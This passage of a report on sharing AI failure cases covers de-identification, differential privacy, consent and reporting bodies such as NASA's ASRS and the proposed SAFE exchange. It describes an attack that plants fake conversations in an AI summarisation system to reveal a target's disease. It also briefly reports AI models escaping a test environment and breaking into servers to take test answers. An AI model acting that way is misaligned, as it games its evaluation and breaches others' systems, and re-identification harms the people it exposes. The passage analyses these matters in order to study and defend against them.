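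In coded form, the pharmacist's case might fill six fields: hospital, drafting a document, omission, suspected incomplete retrieval, found by a relative, and no harm. Even this can single out a report. With five options per field, there are 15,625 possible combinations, so in a collection of 500 reports almost every combination is empty and many of the others contain only one report. A table of two fields has 25 cells, with an average of 20 reports in each. It is much safer, but it can't show whether omissions noticed by relatives tend to come from incomplete retrieval, because that requires three fields.

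Language models can code the texts when there are too many for people to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude, since renamed Anthropic Insights. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The system groups similar summaries, drops groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and has a model describe each remaining group. Another model then removes any description that still seems private. On about 19,500 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category. When Anthropic checked its output from 5,000 real conversations, it found no groups that contained private information.

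Categories can also hide mistakes in the coding. In Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three outside research groups wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations each. They saw only categories and percentages. Since nobody could read the conversations, a badly worded question could produce misleading categories that were hard to catch, and Anthropic withheld all the answers to one question for this reason. Anthropic also warned the researchers that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will supply one, however small. A form for failure cases has the same weakness if it requires a cause and doesn't allow "unknown" as an answer.

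### Minimum cell sizes and fake reports

Collectors usually protect a table of counts by setting a minimum cell size and withholding any cell with fewer than, say, five reports. But a reader can sometimes recover the missing number by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, a table of 100 conversations lists 70% as showing low frustration and 29% as medium, so exactly one must have been high. To prevent this, the collector has to withhold a second cell or the total.

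Fake reports are harder to stop. Suppose only one hospital in a region uses AI to draft discharge letters, and a competitor wants to know whether it has reported an omission. The competitor files four fake reports that belong in the same cell of a table that hides cells with fewer than five reports. If there is no real report, the cell contains four and stays hidden. If the hospital has filed one, the cell contains five and appears in the table, so the competitor learns that a real report exists even though the collector followed its own rule. If the minimum were raised to eleven, the competitor could do the same with ten fake reports.

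The collector can refuse to count reports from contributors it hasn't verified. But then it has to know who its contributors are, and it can no longer accept anonymous reports.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a more elaborate version of this attack on a local copy of Clio. They mixed invented medical conversations with 1,000 public ones and added planted conversations to bring the target's group up to the minimum size. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease. A language model guessing from those facts alone was right 22% of the time. Adding Clio's published summaries raised this to 39% when Clio ran on Claude models. An attacker who answered only when a summary revealed the disease could answer for 17% of the targets and was right every time. When Clio ran on a different family of models, that attacker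 could answer for 65%.

Clio's automated privacy check did not help. In a further test where the attacker knew five symptoms, the published summaries revealed the target's disease in 163 cases across four families of models. The checking model flagged none of these cases and gave more than half of them its best privacy rating. Its stated grounds were that age, gender and common illnesses identify nobody, which is true of each one separately. Larger datasets did help. With Claude models, the share of exposed targets fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000.

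Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. An attacker would have to plant conversations before knowing which period or question a study would cover. Each study also uses only a random sample of Claude's large traffic, so it would probably miss most of the planted conversations. Human reviewers might catch the rest. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that Anthropic did not consider such people in its audit.

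Anthropic's argument would not protect a collection of failure cases, though it is reasonable for Claude. The people who run such a collection normally publish its categories and invite reports from anyone. The collection is also small enough for them to count every report without sampling, so a competitor could plant four fakes in an afternoon. Human review would be the main obstacle, but a plausible fake about a missing medicine is easy to write.

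### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from such tricks by adding a controlled amount of randomness to the results. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Let M be a procedure that turns a collection of reports into a published result. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two collections x and x′ that differ by one report and any set of possible results E,

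Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Adding or removing one report can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65.

To protect a count, the collector can add a random whole number k, positive or negative, with probability

Pr[k] = (1 − e^(−ε)) / (1 + e^(−ε)) × e^(−ε|k|)

This needs no δ. At ε = 0.5, the added number is zero about 24% of the time and between −6 and +6 about 96% of the time. A true count of 300 will therefore usually appear as 294 to 306, an error of at most 2%, while a true count of 3 will usually appear as anything from −3 to 9. An empty cell has a 14% chance of showing 3 or more, so a reader who sees a 3 can't tell whether the true count is zero.

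The same noise makes the competitor's plan less informative. Suppose the collector adds it to every cell's count and publishes only the cells whose noisy count is five or more. A cell with four fake reports and no real one is then published 38% of the time, and adding one real report raises that to 62%. A competitor who began with even odds and then saw the cell would put the chance of a real report at 62%, whereas without the noise they would be certain. Filing more fakes doesn't help, because the guarantee holds whatever the other reports contain.

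The guarantee covers one report in one release, and ε adds up across reports and releases. At ε = 0.5 per release, ten reports from one hospital in the same cell are together protected only at ε = 5, a factor of about 148. A single report that enters twelve monthly running totals is protected only at ε = 6, a factor of about 403. To protect hospitals as well as single reports, a collector has to limit how many reports each hospital contributes to a table or add more noise. Liu and colleagues leave open how to protect people who have several conversations.

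### What the noise removes

Urania, a system from Google, applies differential privacy to summaries like Clio's. It groups conversations around randomised centres, adds noise to each group's size, and discards groups whose noisy size is too small. It then counts keywords from a fixed list, again with noise. A language model writes each summary from the most frequent keywords, without access to the conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes how Google researchers used the system to analyse prompts for AI-generated images.

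Liu and colleagues measured how many topics from a version without privacy protection also appeared in Urania's summaries. The overlap fell from 0.723 at the loosest privacy setting to 0.078 at the strictest, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting had a total ε of at least 4, which gives much weaker protection than the ε of 0.5 in the worked example.

Many summaries became too vague to use. In one conversation, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The unprotected system filed it under Russian language support, and Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". AI judges still preferred the private summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons. That is weak evidence of quality, because both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored them separately. Liu and colleagues suspect that human readers would be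 more likely to notice the lost detail.

The gain in privacy is real but hard to express as a single number. Liu and colleagues tested whether a detector could tell if one sensitive conversation had been in the data. It scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the unprotected version (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), so the test was too weak to separate them by much. Annamalai and colleagues, one of whom also worked on Urania, used their stronger attack. Every disease the attacker named was correct against Clio running on Claude models, compared with 48% against Urania at ε = 25, where the noise had put unrelated diseases into some summaries. An ε that high provides almost no formal guarantee, but it still did better than the AI privacy check.

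Coded tables seem to keep more information than summaries under the same protection. The system in *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) sorts each conversation into categories and subcategories, then publishes an artificial table with approximately the same statistics. In their test, a model answered factual questions about a large public set of conversations using only the published material. At ε = 1, it answered 63.0% correctly from SHIP's table and 6.0% from Urania's summaries. The comparison favours SHIP, which was designed to answer such questions, while Urania is meant for open-ended exploration. SHIP's score also fell to 53.3% at ε = 5, where less noise should have helped, so small differences between scores mean little. But two simpler kinds of coded table scored 35.0% and 45.3%, and the gap between all the tables and the summaries is too large to dismiss.

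Rare categories and long sequences were still difficult to keep. Rare categories can fall below the noise, and SHIP fills some of the gaps with categories that a language model predicts, which doesn't help with a failure nobody expected. When conversations moved through several topics, SHIP's table showed too many short paths and lost the longer ones, because each long path was rare even when its topics were common. The failures of AI agents are often sequences of this kind. "Incomplete retrieval" can survive as a category, but the order in which the record system closed one list, opened another and answered the tool's query probably can't.

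These experiments also used much more data than most collections of failure cases contain. The public set of conversations that Chen and colleagues used has about 838,000 entries, more than 500 times as many as the AI Incident Database. Noise of plus or minus 6 would not hide a doubling of omissions from 300 to 600. But a new kind of failure starts with one report, and differential privacy is designed to hide whether any single report is present. With only three reports of the missing medicines, a collector who wants to warn other hospitals has to publish something like the merged paragraph and accept that its protection depends on the editor's judgement and the testers' failure to break it.

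## What contributors agree to, and how consent fails

Rewriting a case lowers but does not eliminate the chance that somebody identifies the contributor, so collectors usually ask contributors to accept the remaining risk. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and it must be as easy to withdraw as to give. To give informed consent to sharing a failure case, a contributor would have to know who will receive it, what the recipients may do with it, how likely they are to identify anyone, and what the contributor can take back later.

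A request that met this standard might tell the pharmacist (the figures are invented):

> We will share your full report with two named researchers. The supplier will receive a description of the fault and the version of the tool. We will publish a summary. Testers using current AI models tried to identify the contributors behind 100 similar summaries and named two correctly. A colleague who remembers that Sunday will probably recognise yours. You can have the report deleted until 1 May. After that we can stop sharing it, but we cannot recall copies. We will ask you again before using it for anything else.

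### What reporting forms offer

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by AI companies, security bodies and incident databases. Three let reporters stay anonymous, nine have a way to make reports public, and eight pass reports to other organisations. Six of those eight do not allow anonymity. These six may well remove the reporter's name before passing a report on, but the reporter has to trust them to do it. Researchers who look for flaws told Longpre and colleagues that they were unclear about anonymity, publication and where their reports would go.

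The comparison also covers what each form collects, from the reporter's contact details to evidence and steps for reproducing the flaw. None of its categories is about whether the people who appear in the evidence have agreed to be included.

Longpre and colleagues built their own form, also called FLARE-AI, which gives reporters more control. A reporter can write and download a report without giving a name or storing anything on a server, then choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. But each recipient then applies its own rules, so a reporter who sends a report to five organisations has five sets of terms to read.

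### The Anthropic Interviewer dispute

The best-documented disagreement about consent concerns the 1,250 interviews with professionals that Anthropic published on 4 December 2025. Anthropic (2025) recruited the participants through crowdwork platforms, and its AI interviewer, a version of Claude, questioned each for 10 to 15 minutes. Anthropic said that all participants had given informed consent to the research and to the public release of their transcripts.

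Li, who matched six of the interviews with scientists to published work, objected that Anthropic had not disclosed the full consent process and that participants could reasonably have expected anonymity. In the general workforce interviews, the AI interviewer promised that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you" and said the insights would improve Anthropic's understanding of AI at work. The day after the release, Li sent Anthropic some of the matches and asked it to take the data down, at least temporarily, explain the risk to the participants and seek their consent again.

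Anthropic's privacy team and the main contact for the data replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts. Anthropic had also advised participants to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It regarded the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then edited the dataset's description to make clear that the consent covered raw transcripts, and had done nothing further by 8 January 2026.

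Anthropic has a fair point about publication, because someone who agrees to the release of a raw transcript has agreed to more exposure than the redacted version creates. The promise Li quotes is also narrower than a promise of anonymity, since Anthropic itself attributed nothing to anyone. That promise comes from the workforce interviews, not the interviews with the scientists Li identified.

Li's objection is stronger on risk. The interviewer asked each scientist to describe a recent project from first idea to final output, which is hard to do without revealing identifying information. In several of the matched interviews, follow-up questions drew out details that together pointed to one publication. In Northeastern University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026), Li says that people share information gradually in such conversations and "may not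 fully realize what they have shared". Advice to leave out identifying details helps only people who can tell which details those are. Unless the consent form explained that an AI agent could search the web for a described project, the scientists agreed to publication without knowing its main risk.

In February 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson repeated to Northeastern University that participants had known their answers would be public. The spokesperson added that Anthropic follows rigorous de-identification protocols in "standard research contexts where anonymization is expected", which suggests that Anthropic did not consider this study one of them. Wen and Li notified Anthropic again in October 2026, after their attack on all 1,250 interviews. Neither Wen and Li nor Northeastern University mentions Anthropic withdrawing the data or asking participants for consent again. Wen and Li kept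 their 43 matches private because publishing them could expose participants or implicate the wrong people, so participants can't find out from the paper whether they are among the 43. The edited description doesn't help them either, because its readers are people who download the data.

Anthropic has used other terms for interviews with Claude's own users. For *What 81,000 people*, a study based on interviews from December 2025, it told users beforehand that it might publish their responses with identifying information removed, and staff checked the selected quotations by hand. Those interviews took place around the time of Li's first email, so the terms were probably not a response to it. For sessions since 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may publish de-identified responses "consistent with the choices you make during a session, where applicable". If the session offers a real choice about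 publication, these terms come closer to specific consent than a single agreement to everything does.

### Risks that grow after the agreement

Even an accurate estimate of the risk goes out of date. Wen and Li gave the same 143 invented interviews to models released at different times. GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, named 42% of the people correctly when it could search the web, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, named 95% at its highest reasoning setting. At least one model had already solved each of these interviews, and GPT-4.1 Mini was small even for its time, so the general risk rose by less than this in those 15 months. But a participant who agreed in spring 2025 based on a test with GPT-4.1 Mini would have had a badly outdated idea of the risk by July 2026.

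New material on the web also increases the risk, so a collector can honestly report only the current figure, with a warning that it will probably rise.

### People nobody asked

The pharmacist's signed consent covers only the pharmacist, but the original report also includes Ruth Ames's medicines, her daughter's telephone call and Dr Lin's mistake, and it reveals how Eastmoor Hospital organises its records. In the Anthropic interviews, some scientists criticised colleagues who were not interviewed. A reader who identifies one of these scientists from a paper can look for the criticised colleague among the paper's other authors.

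Asking everyone for consent solves only part of the problem. Ruth could agree to share details of her medicines, and an authorised manager could agree for the hospital, though not for its patients. But Dr Lin has good reason to refuse, and if that refusal could stop the report, anyone who made a mistake could prevent others from learning about it. It seems better to let the report go ahead and remove the details about Dr Lin personally. The report can still describe the omission without naming the person who signed the letter.

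Employees can also give away other people's information without noticing. Under its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic stores the related conversation when a user rates an answer with a thumbs up or down. A nurse who pasted a patient's chart into a personal account and then gave the answer a thumbs down would submit the chart as feedback. Hospitals that buy an AI tool usually have a separate contract, but it wouldn't cover the nurse's own account.

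### When refusing is costly

Consent is not freely given if people lose something important by refusing. A pharmacist whose manager asks for the case may worry that a refusal will look like a cover-up. A patient may not want to disappoint the team treating her. The hospital is in a similar position if the supplier will repair the tool only for customers who hand over their logs.

Paid research has a milder form of the problem. If Anthropic made public release a condition of the interview, a crowdworker who objected had to give up the fee. A collector can avoid this by paying for the interview before asking about publication. It can likewise send warnings to every hospital, including those that haven't contributed a case.

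### A choice that people misunderstood

In summer 2025, some ChatGPT users discovered that conversations they thought were private could be found through Google. When a user created a link to a conversation, ChatGPT offered a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", and a line underneath explained that ticking it allowed the chat to appear in web searches. The box was unticked by default, but Google still indexed more than 4,500 shared conversations, some highly personal, according to Fortune (2025). Dataconomy later relayed a report by 404 Media that a researcher had copied nearly 100,000.

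Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, argues the confusion was understandable. To answer correctly, a user had to know that strangers can't guess such a link, that search engines keep an index of pages, and that ChatGPT could control whether the conversation was included in it. Many people tick boxes just to get on with what they were doing. Others may have assumed the box couldn't be referring to Google, because hardly anyone would want their conversation to appear there. OpenAI removed the option after complaints. Its head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the option had created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things they didn't intend to".

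Clearer wording may not be enough. In Meta's AI app, one button posted a conversation to a public feed and another created a link for specific people. Willison praised the app's labels, but the press had already reported that users were publishing embarrassing secrets on the feed. Meta may have improved the labels after those reports.

Nolan (2026) reported in *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* that shared conversations with Claude appeared in Google results in July 2026, some of them containing names, addresses and cryptocurrency wallet keys. Anthropic replied that it gives search engines no list of shared chats and that users who share a conversation make it publicly accessible. It also told Axios (*Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search*, 2026) that search engines can find a chat only after someone posts its link where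 search engines can see it, such as on a forum.

The person who makes a shared link public may not be the user who created it. A pharmacist might send a collector a link to a conversation as evidence, expecting only one person to open it. If the collector puts the link in a public report, a search engine can index the whole conversation. Collectors should copy the passage they need and ask the contributor to delete the link.

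### New uses

A collector that obtained the apixaban case to warn hospitals may later want to make a hidden test from it, give it to a journalist or train a model on it. Broad permission would cover all of these uses, but a contributor who gives it can't know what they are agreeing to. Under its current interview terms, Anthropic may use responses for research and product improvement and share them with outside researchers or journalists, subject to the participant's choices where these apply. It may also combine responses with aggregated summaries of how participants use Claude, and analyse one person's interviews together. Linking interviews lets researchers study how a person's opinions change, but it also puts more clues to that person's identity in one place.

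Feedback can be put to a second use in the same way. In an archived version of its privacy policy, Anthropic reserved the right to train models on material that users reported. A user who reports a faulty answer probably wants the company to fix it and may not expect the conversation to become training material.

Narrow permission has a drawback too, since the collector has to find the pharmacist again before trying a useful idea nobody foresaw. A reasonable compromise is to list the expected uses, let the contributor refuse any of them, and ask again about anything not on the list.

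### What withdrawal can still achieve

The right to withdraw is worth less at each later stage:

| Stage of the case | What the collector can still do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Received, with the contributor's name attached | Delete the whole report | The hospital's and supplier's own logs |
| Link to the contributor destroyed | Delete it only if the contributor can show which report is theirs | Otherwise, the whole report |
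| Sent to approved researchers | End their access and demand deletion | What they have learned or published |
| Counted in a published table | Leave it out of the next edition | The old table |
| Published in full | Remove it from the collector's website | Every copy |
| Used to train a model | Leave it out of future training, if someone can find it | The trained model |

Removing the link between a report and its author protects the author but can make withdrawal impossible. The consent form for *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of donated ChatGPT histories, gave participants the right to withdraw at any time. It also stated that the researchers could not delete a history after donation, because they kept no record of whose it was. A collector can keep withdrawal possible by giving each contributor a random code and storing the same code with the report. The contributor can then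 request deletion without giving a name, though an employer who finds the contributor's code has proof of who wrote the report.

Withdrawing a case from a table of counts can draw attention to it. If a table shows seven omissions in March and six in a corrected edition, a reader can work out that someone withdrew a report of an omission. Making such corrections in batches is safer.

Once a case is published, the collector no longer controls what happens to it. AOL took its users' search histories offline within days of releasing them in 2006, but copies survived, and Ko and colleagues used them to identify people twenty years later. When Nolan wrote about the Claude chats, they no longer appeared in the Google search, but many of the links still worked. Information used to train models can also be hard to find when a person asks for it. Anthropic explains that its ability to find it is limited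 because it does not link personal data in its training material to specific individuals.

### Remedies and their limits

A collector can ask for consent to each kind of sharing separately. The pharmacist might let researchers see the full record, let the public see the summary, and refuse to send anything to the supplier. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people probe whether they are talking to an AI, published participants' written questions openly but restricted the voice recordings to vetted researchers who submit a proposal. Separate consent would let each participant accept one kind of release and refuse the other. However, every extra question makes the form longer, and people can misread even one, as happened with the ChatGPT box.

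A delay before publication lets contributors change their minds while deletion still works, and lets the collector attack its own data first. Li had first results within a day of the release. At Li's cost per interview, Anthropic could have run a similar attack on the whole collection for under $625 and told participants the result before publishing. A supplier may also delete its logs during the delay. But another patient could miss a blood thinner in the meantime, so the collector should send hospitals a short warning at once and hold back only the detailed case.

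Some sharing can rest on grounds other than consent. Longpre and colleagues point to Article 73 of the EU AI Act as an early example of mandatory incident reporting. A legal duty to report removes the need to persuade people who would rather hide a failure. But it only justifies sending the report to the authority, not publishing it, and it doesn't cover the pharmacist's near miss. For its interviews, Anthropic relies on scientific research and its "legitimate interests" as well as on consent. Under the GDPR, people can object to processing based on legitimate interests, but an organisation with compelling reasons may continue. Relying on such grounds is more honest than relying on a form the patient never saw, but it leaves the patient with less control, so the collector must be able to defend the risk as well as the benefit.

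The remaining remedy is to ask for consent again when the risk changes. A collector could repeat its re-identification attack each year with the newest models and contact everyone whose case had become easier to trace. Some people will have changed jobs or will not answer. If the collector treats silence as agreement, it no longer has real consent, and if it treats silence as refusal, it gradually loses its older cases. Refusing does little for contributors whose cases are already public. The collector would also need an up-to-date list of contributors' names and addresses, which would be the most damaging document in the collection if it leaked or a court ordered its disclosure.

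## Trustees who hold the full record

Someone has to know who the pharmacist is, at least for a few days, because a first report rarely answers every question. A trustee is an independent body that holds the full records and owes duties to the contributors. In the hospital's case, it would receive the report with the pharmacist's name, call the pharmacist to ask exactly what the note on the old medication list said, and then separate the name from the account of the failure. It would then warn other hospitals that use the tool, publish the lesson, and finally delete the name or lock it away. The hospital's managers and the supplier would see only what the trustee released.

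Trustees face a difficult choice about how long to keep a contributor's name. If they delete it at once, they can't ask the contributor whether the words "old chart" confused the tool, but if they keep names for years, they build up a list that a thief or an angry employer would want. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the US space agency NASA has run since 1976, deals with this by giving the name back to the person who reported.

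### Why NASA holds the reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots about the incident but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

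The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason not to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA as recognising that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. So the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA doesn't license pilots or fine airlines, it has no airline's reputation to protect, and its researchers already studied human error. The FAA agreed to fund the system and give people an incentive to use it.

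### From receipt to the returned strip

Each ASRS form has an identification strip at the top, with the reporter's name and contact details. Reports arrive by post, through a website, or from an airline's own reporting system. Two analysts read each one within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

NASA first looks for reports that the system does not protect. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the rules, requires NASA to send information about crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and information about accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA. NASA leaves the names on these reports, so contributors need to know the exceptions before they write one.

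The analysts also look for urgent hazards and send a de-identified alert about any they find to whoever can fix it, though NASA has no power to order repairs. In 2023, Los Angeles airport responded to an alert about confusing taxiway markings by saying it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge.

Next, the analysts group reports of the same event, which may have come from a pilot, a controller and a mechanic. They pick out the reports that deserve closer study and may telephone a reporter to clear something up. NASA then date-stamps the identification strip, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy.

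Removing the strip is the easy part of de-identification. The analysts also remove or generalise names, dates and times in the story, and replace the airport's name with the placeholder "ZZZ" (AOPA, *Safety through confidentiality*). The process protects third parties as well as the reporter, and NASA (2021) describes it as case-by-case work that takes operational experience. Every analyst has at least ten years in a job such as flying, air traffic control or maintenance. A trustee for AI failure cases would need analysts with equivalent experience, since only someone like a hospital pharmacist would notice that a particular carry-over note is peculiar to one hospital.

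After a final check, the coded record goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original. For reports that the analysts did not select for closer study, NASA keeps only a broad category.

A trustee for AI failure reports could copy most of this, but it could not destroy the whole original. A pilot writes a report from memory, and the coded record keeps most of its useful information. In the pharmacist's case, the decisive evidence is the tool's query and the record system's response. Without them, the trustee could not check the cause or rerun the failure after an update. It would have to destroy the identifying details and keep a technical record, with an invented patient in place of Ruth Ames.

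The trustee would also have to collect evidence from people who didn't write the report. The supplier holds the model's change history, but asking about one hospital's Sunday session would identify the pharmacist. The trustee could instead ask for the full change history of every version in use, or run the case on the supplier's ordinary product.

### What pilots get in return

Pilots who report incidents get confidentiality and can also be protected from punishment. The pilot Gabriel Accascina gives an example in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction to "remain clear" of restricted airspace, so it sounded like permission to enter. Accascina flew through a corner of the airspace and reported it to NASA.

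The FAA might learn of such a violation from its own controllers. It can then investigate and formally find that the pilot broke a rule, but under the circular it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct showing that the pilot lacks the qualifications or competence to fly.
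3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
4. The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she learned or should have learned of it.

The returned strip is the proof that the fourth condition requires. NASA never has to confirm who reported, because the pilot has the only evidence and decides whether to produce it.

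The protection falls short of full immunity, because a finding of violation can stay on the pilot's record and, under the third condition, rules out a second waiver for five years. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using the reports themselves in enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents, but the waiver of penalties rests only on the circular, which states that it does not have the force of law.

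AI has no obvious counterpart to this bargain. The FAA could promise not to punish pilots because it was the body that would have punished them. A hospital pharmacist has to worry about an employer, a professional regulator and perhaps a patient's lawyer, and none of them can make promises for the others. A trustee can keep the pharmacist's name from all of them, but it can't promise that they won't act against the pharmacist. An AI company that reports its own failure also has to worry about customers and competitors.

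### Volume, record and biases

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million. NASA says ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, although it counted 8,846 in February 2026. It issued 36 alerts that month, or about one for every 250 reports, which suggests that a busy trustee spends most of its time reading reports that need no urgent action.

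The FAA stated in 2021 that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. That is an impressive record for 45 years, though the FAA is a partner in the programme and not an outside auditor. NASA's practice of destroying what it doesn't need must have helped, because an intruder would find only the strips of recent reports. But the claim is about leaks from NASA, and doesn't cover re-identification by a co-pilot who recognises the flight in a de-identified story, or by an AI agent that compares the public database with old news and flight records.

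The reports are a poor guide to how often things go wrong. *ASRS Database Online* warns users that NASA does not verify them. Pilots wrote 69% of the reports in February 2026 and mechanics wrote 3%, which can't mean that pilots cause or witness 23 times as many problems. Pilots fly every day with a licence at stake, so they have more to gain from the waiver. The number of reports also depends on the amount of flying, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean that flying has become safer. The total fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic reduced air travel.

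An AI trustee would have the same problem. If it could protect clinicians but not the clerks who use the same tool, its files would contain mostly clinical errors, and a careless reader would conclude that the tool was worse at medicine than at billing.

Opening more reporting channels helps. Wei and Heim describe a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the FAA's reports and added information to another 7% that other sources had also submitted. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for people in different jobs. With AI agents, the user, the customer's IT staff and the supplier each hold part of the record, so a second report of the same event could be more useful than it is in aviation.

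### Three designs for AI

A government body is the closest copy of the aviation model. In *Message Incoming*, a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked the US Congress to fund a voluntary reporting hub at the standards institute NIST. Like NASA, NIST imposes no penalties and works closely with industry. Contributors could reveal their identity to the hub's staff alone, and the form would require as little information as possible. Employees who reported would get legal protection against retaliation. They estimated the hub's cost at $10–25 million a year.

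The hub would be less strict than ASRS about who else sees a report. Under ASRS, NASA can pass on crimes and accidents but otherwise withholds anything that might reveal a name. The hub's staff could pass incidents to the Justice Department and to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, with unspecified steps to limit retribution against organisations that had reported voluntarily. Without knowing what those steps are, a company's lawyer might well advise against reporting.

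MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, started an exchange in October 2024. An organisation that submits an AI security incident may join the group that receives anonymised incidents from others, according to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative*. This discourages freeloading, and Croxton and colleagues suggested something similar, with fuller data access for those who share their own. But MITRE kept the number of required fields low to encourage reports, so an organisation could join by submitting one with little detail. Membership is also no use to the pharmacist, who is an individual, and a small hospital that has never had a recordable incident can't get the warnings.

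The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, runs the most closed of the three. Its members signed a sharing agreement in March 2025, and its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They exchange information on vulnerabilities, on threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and on capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement permits only nine kinds of use for this information, all tied to safety or security. The forum reports that sharing has led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it gives no examples, so outsiders have to take this on trust.

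A case about a missing blood thinner would hardly fit the forum's categories, and the pharmacist couldn't submit it anyway. The forum's members are also the suppliers, so its nine permitted uses include generating synthetic training data to fix known safety gaps. That is a good use of a vulnerability report, but it would make a failure case useless as a hidden test.

The forum keeps its exchange separate from official reporting, and it told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. Its reason is that companies would share less if telling colleagues about a problem created a legal duty to report it to a regulator. The same concern led the FAA to turn to NASA.

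### The SAFE proposal

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to take the answers to the test. Ten days later, Anthropic described three models that had attacked real targets during evaluations because a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. On 4 August, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The alliance was a week old and had more than 120 member organisations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting.

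According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report when an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. They would also have to report certain near misses. The draft states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company would have to report such an event even if its model had believed it was in a simulation.

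Members would also preserve the prompts, the traces of what the agent did, its tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved. The deadlines are short:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
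| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Report on the progress of repairs |

The 72-hour limit comes from Cybersecurity Dive, which adds that security, legal and investigative constraints could delay the 30-day report. Four business days is enough time to state what happened, but seldom enough to explain why. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines produce unreliable reports when they assume the cause has been fully analysed, so SAFE's first report would need a "cause unknown" box.

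An Nvidia executive told Axios that SAFE follows the ASRS model and compared the software around an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) likewise describes ASRS as a system for analysing accidents. Both descriptions confuse confidential reporting with accident investigation. ASRS relies on what people choose to report and refers accidents to investigators. Flight recorders are used in those investigations, where everyone involved knows the airline and crew. SAFE asks for evidence as revealing as a flight recorder's but promises the confidentiality NASA gives ASRS reports, and it would have to work much harder than NASA to keep that promise.

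SAFE also lacks the incentive, because it offers no formal safe harbour. A company that reports gets no protection from penalties or lawsuits over what it discloses. The alliance is counting on security teams' habit of sharing threat information, and an Nvidia security officer reported "very little pushback", but that reassurance came from people who had already joined. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models matter most here, had not joined when the alliance published the draft.

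In early September 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still presented SAFE as a request for comments. The alliance does not appear to have announced a final version or a start date by early December. Even if it adopts the draft unchanged, SAFE would not cover the apixaban case, because the discharge tool did not enter anyone's system or leak anything.

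### Who pays, and who gets a vote

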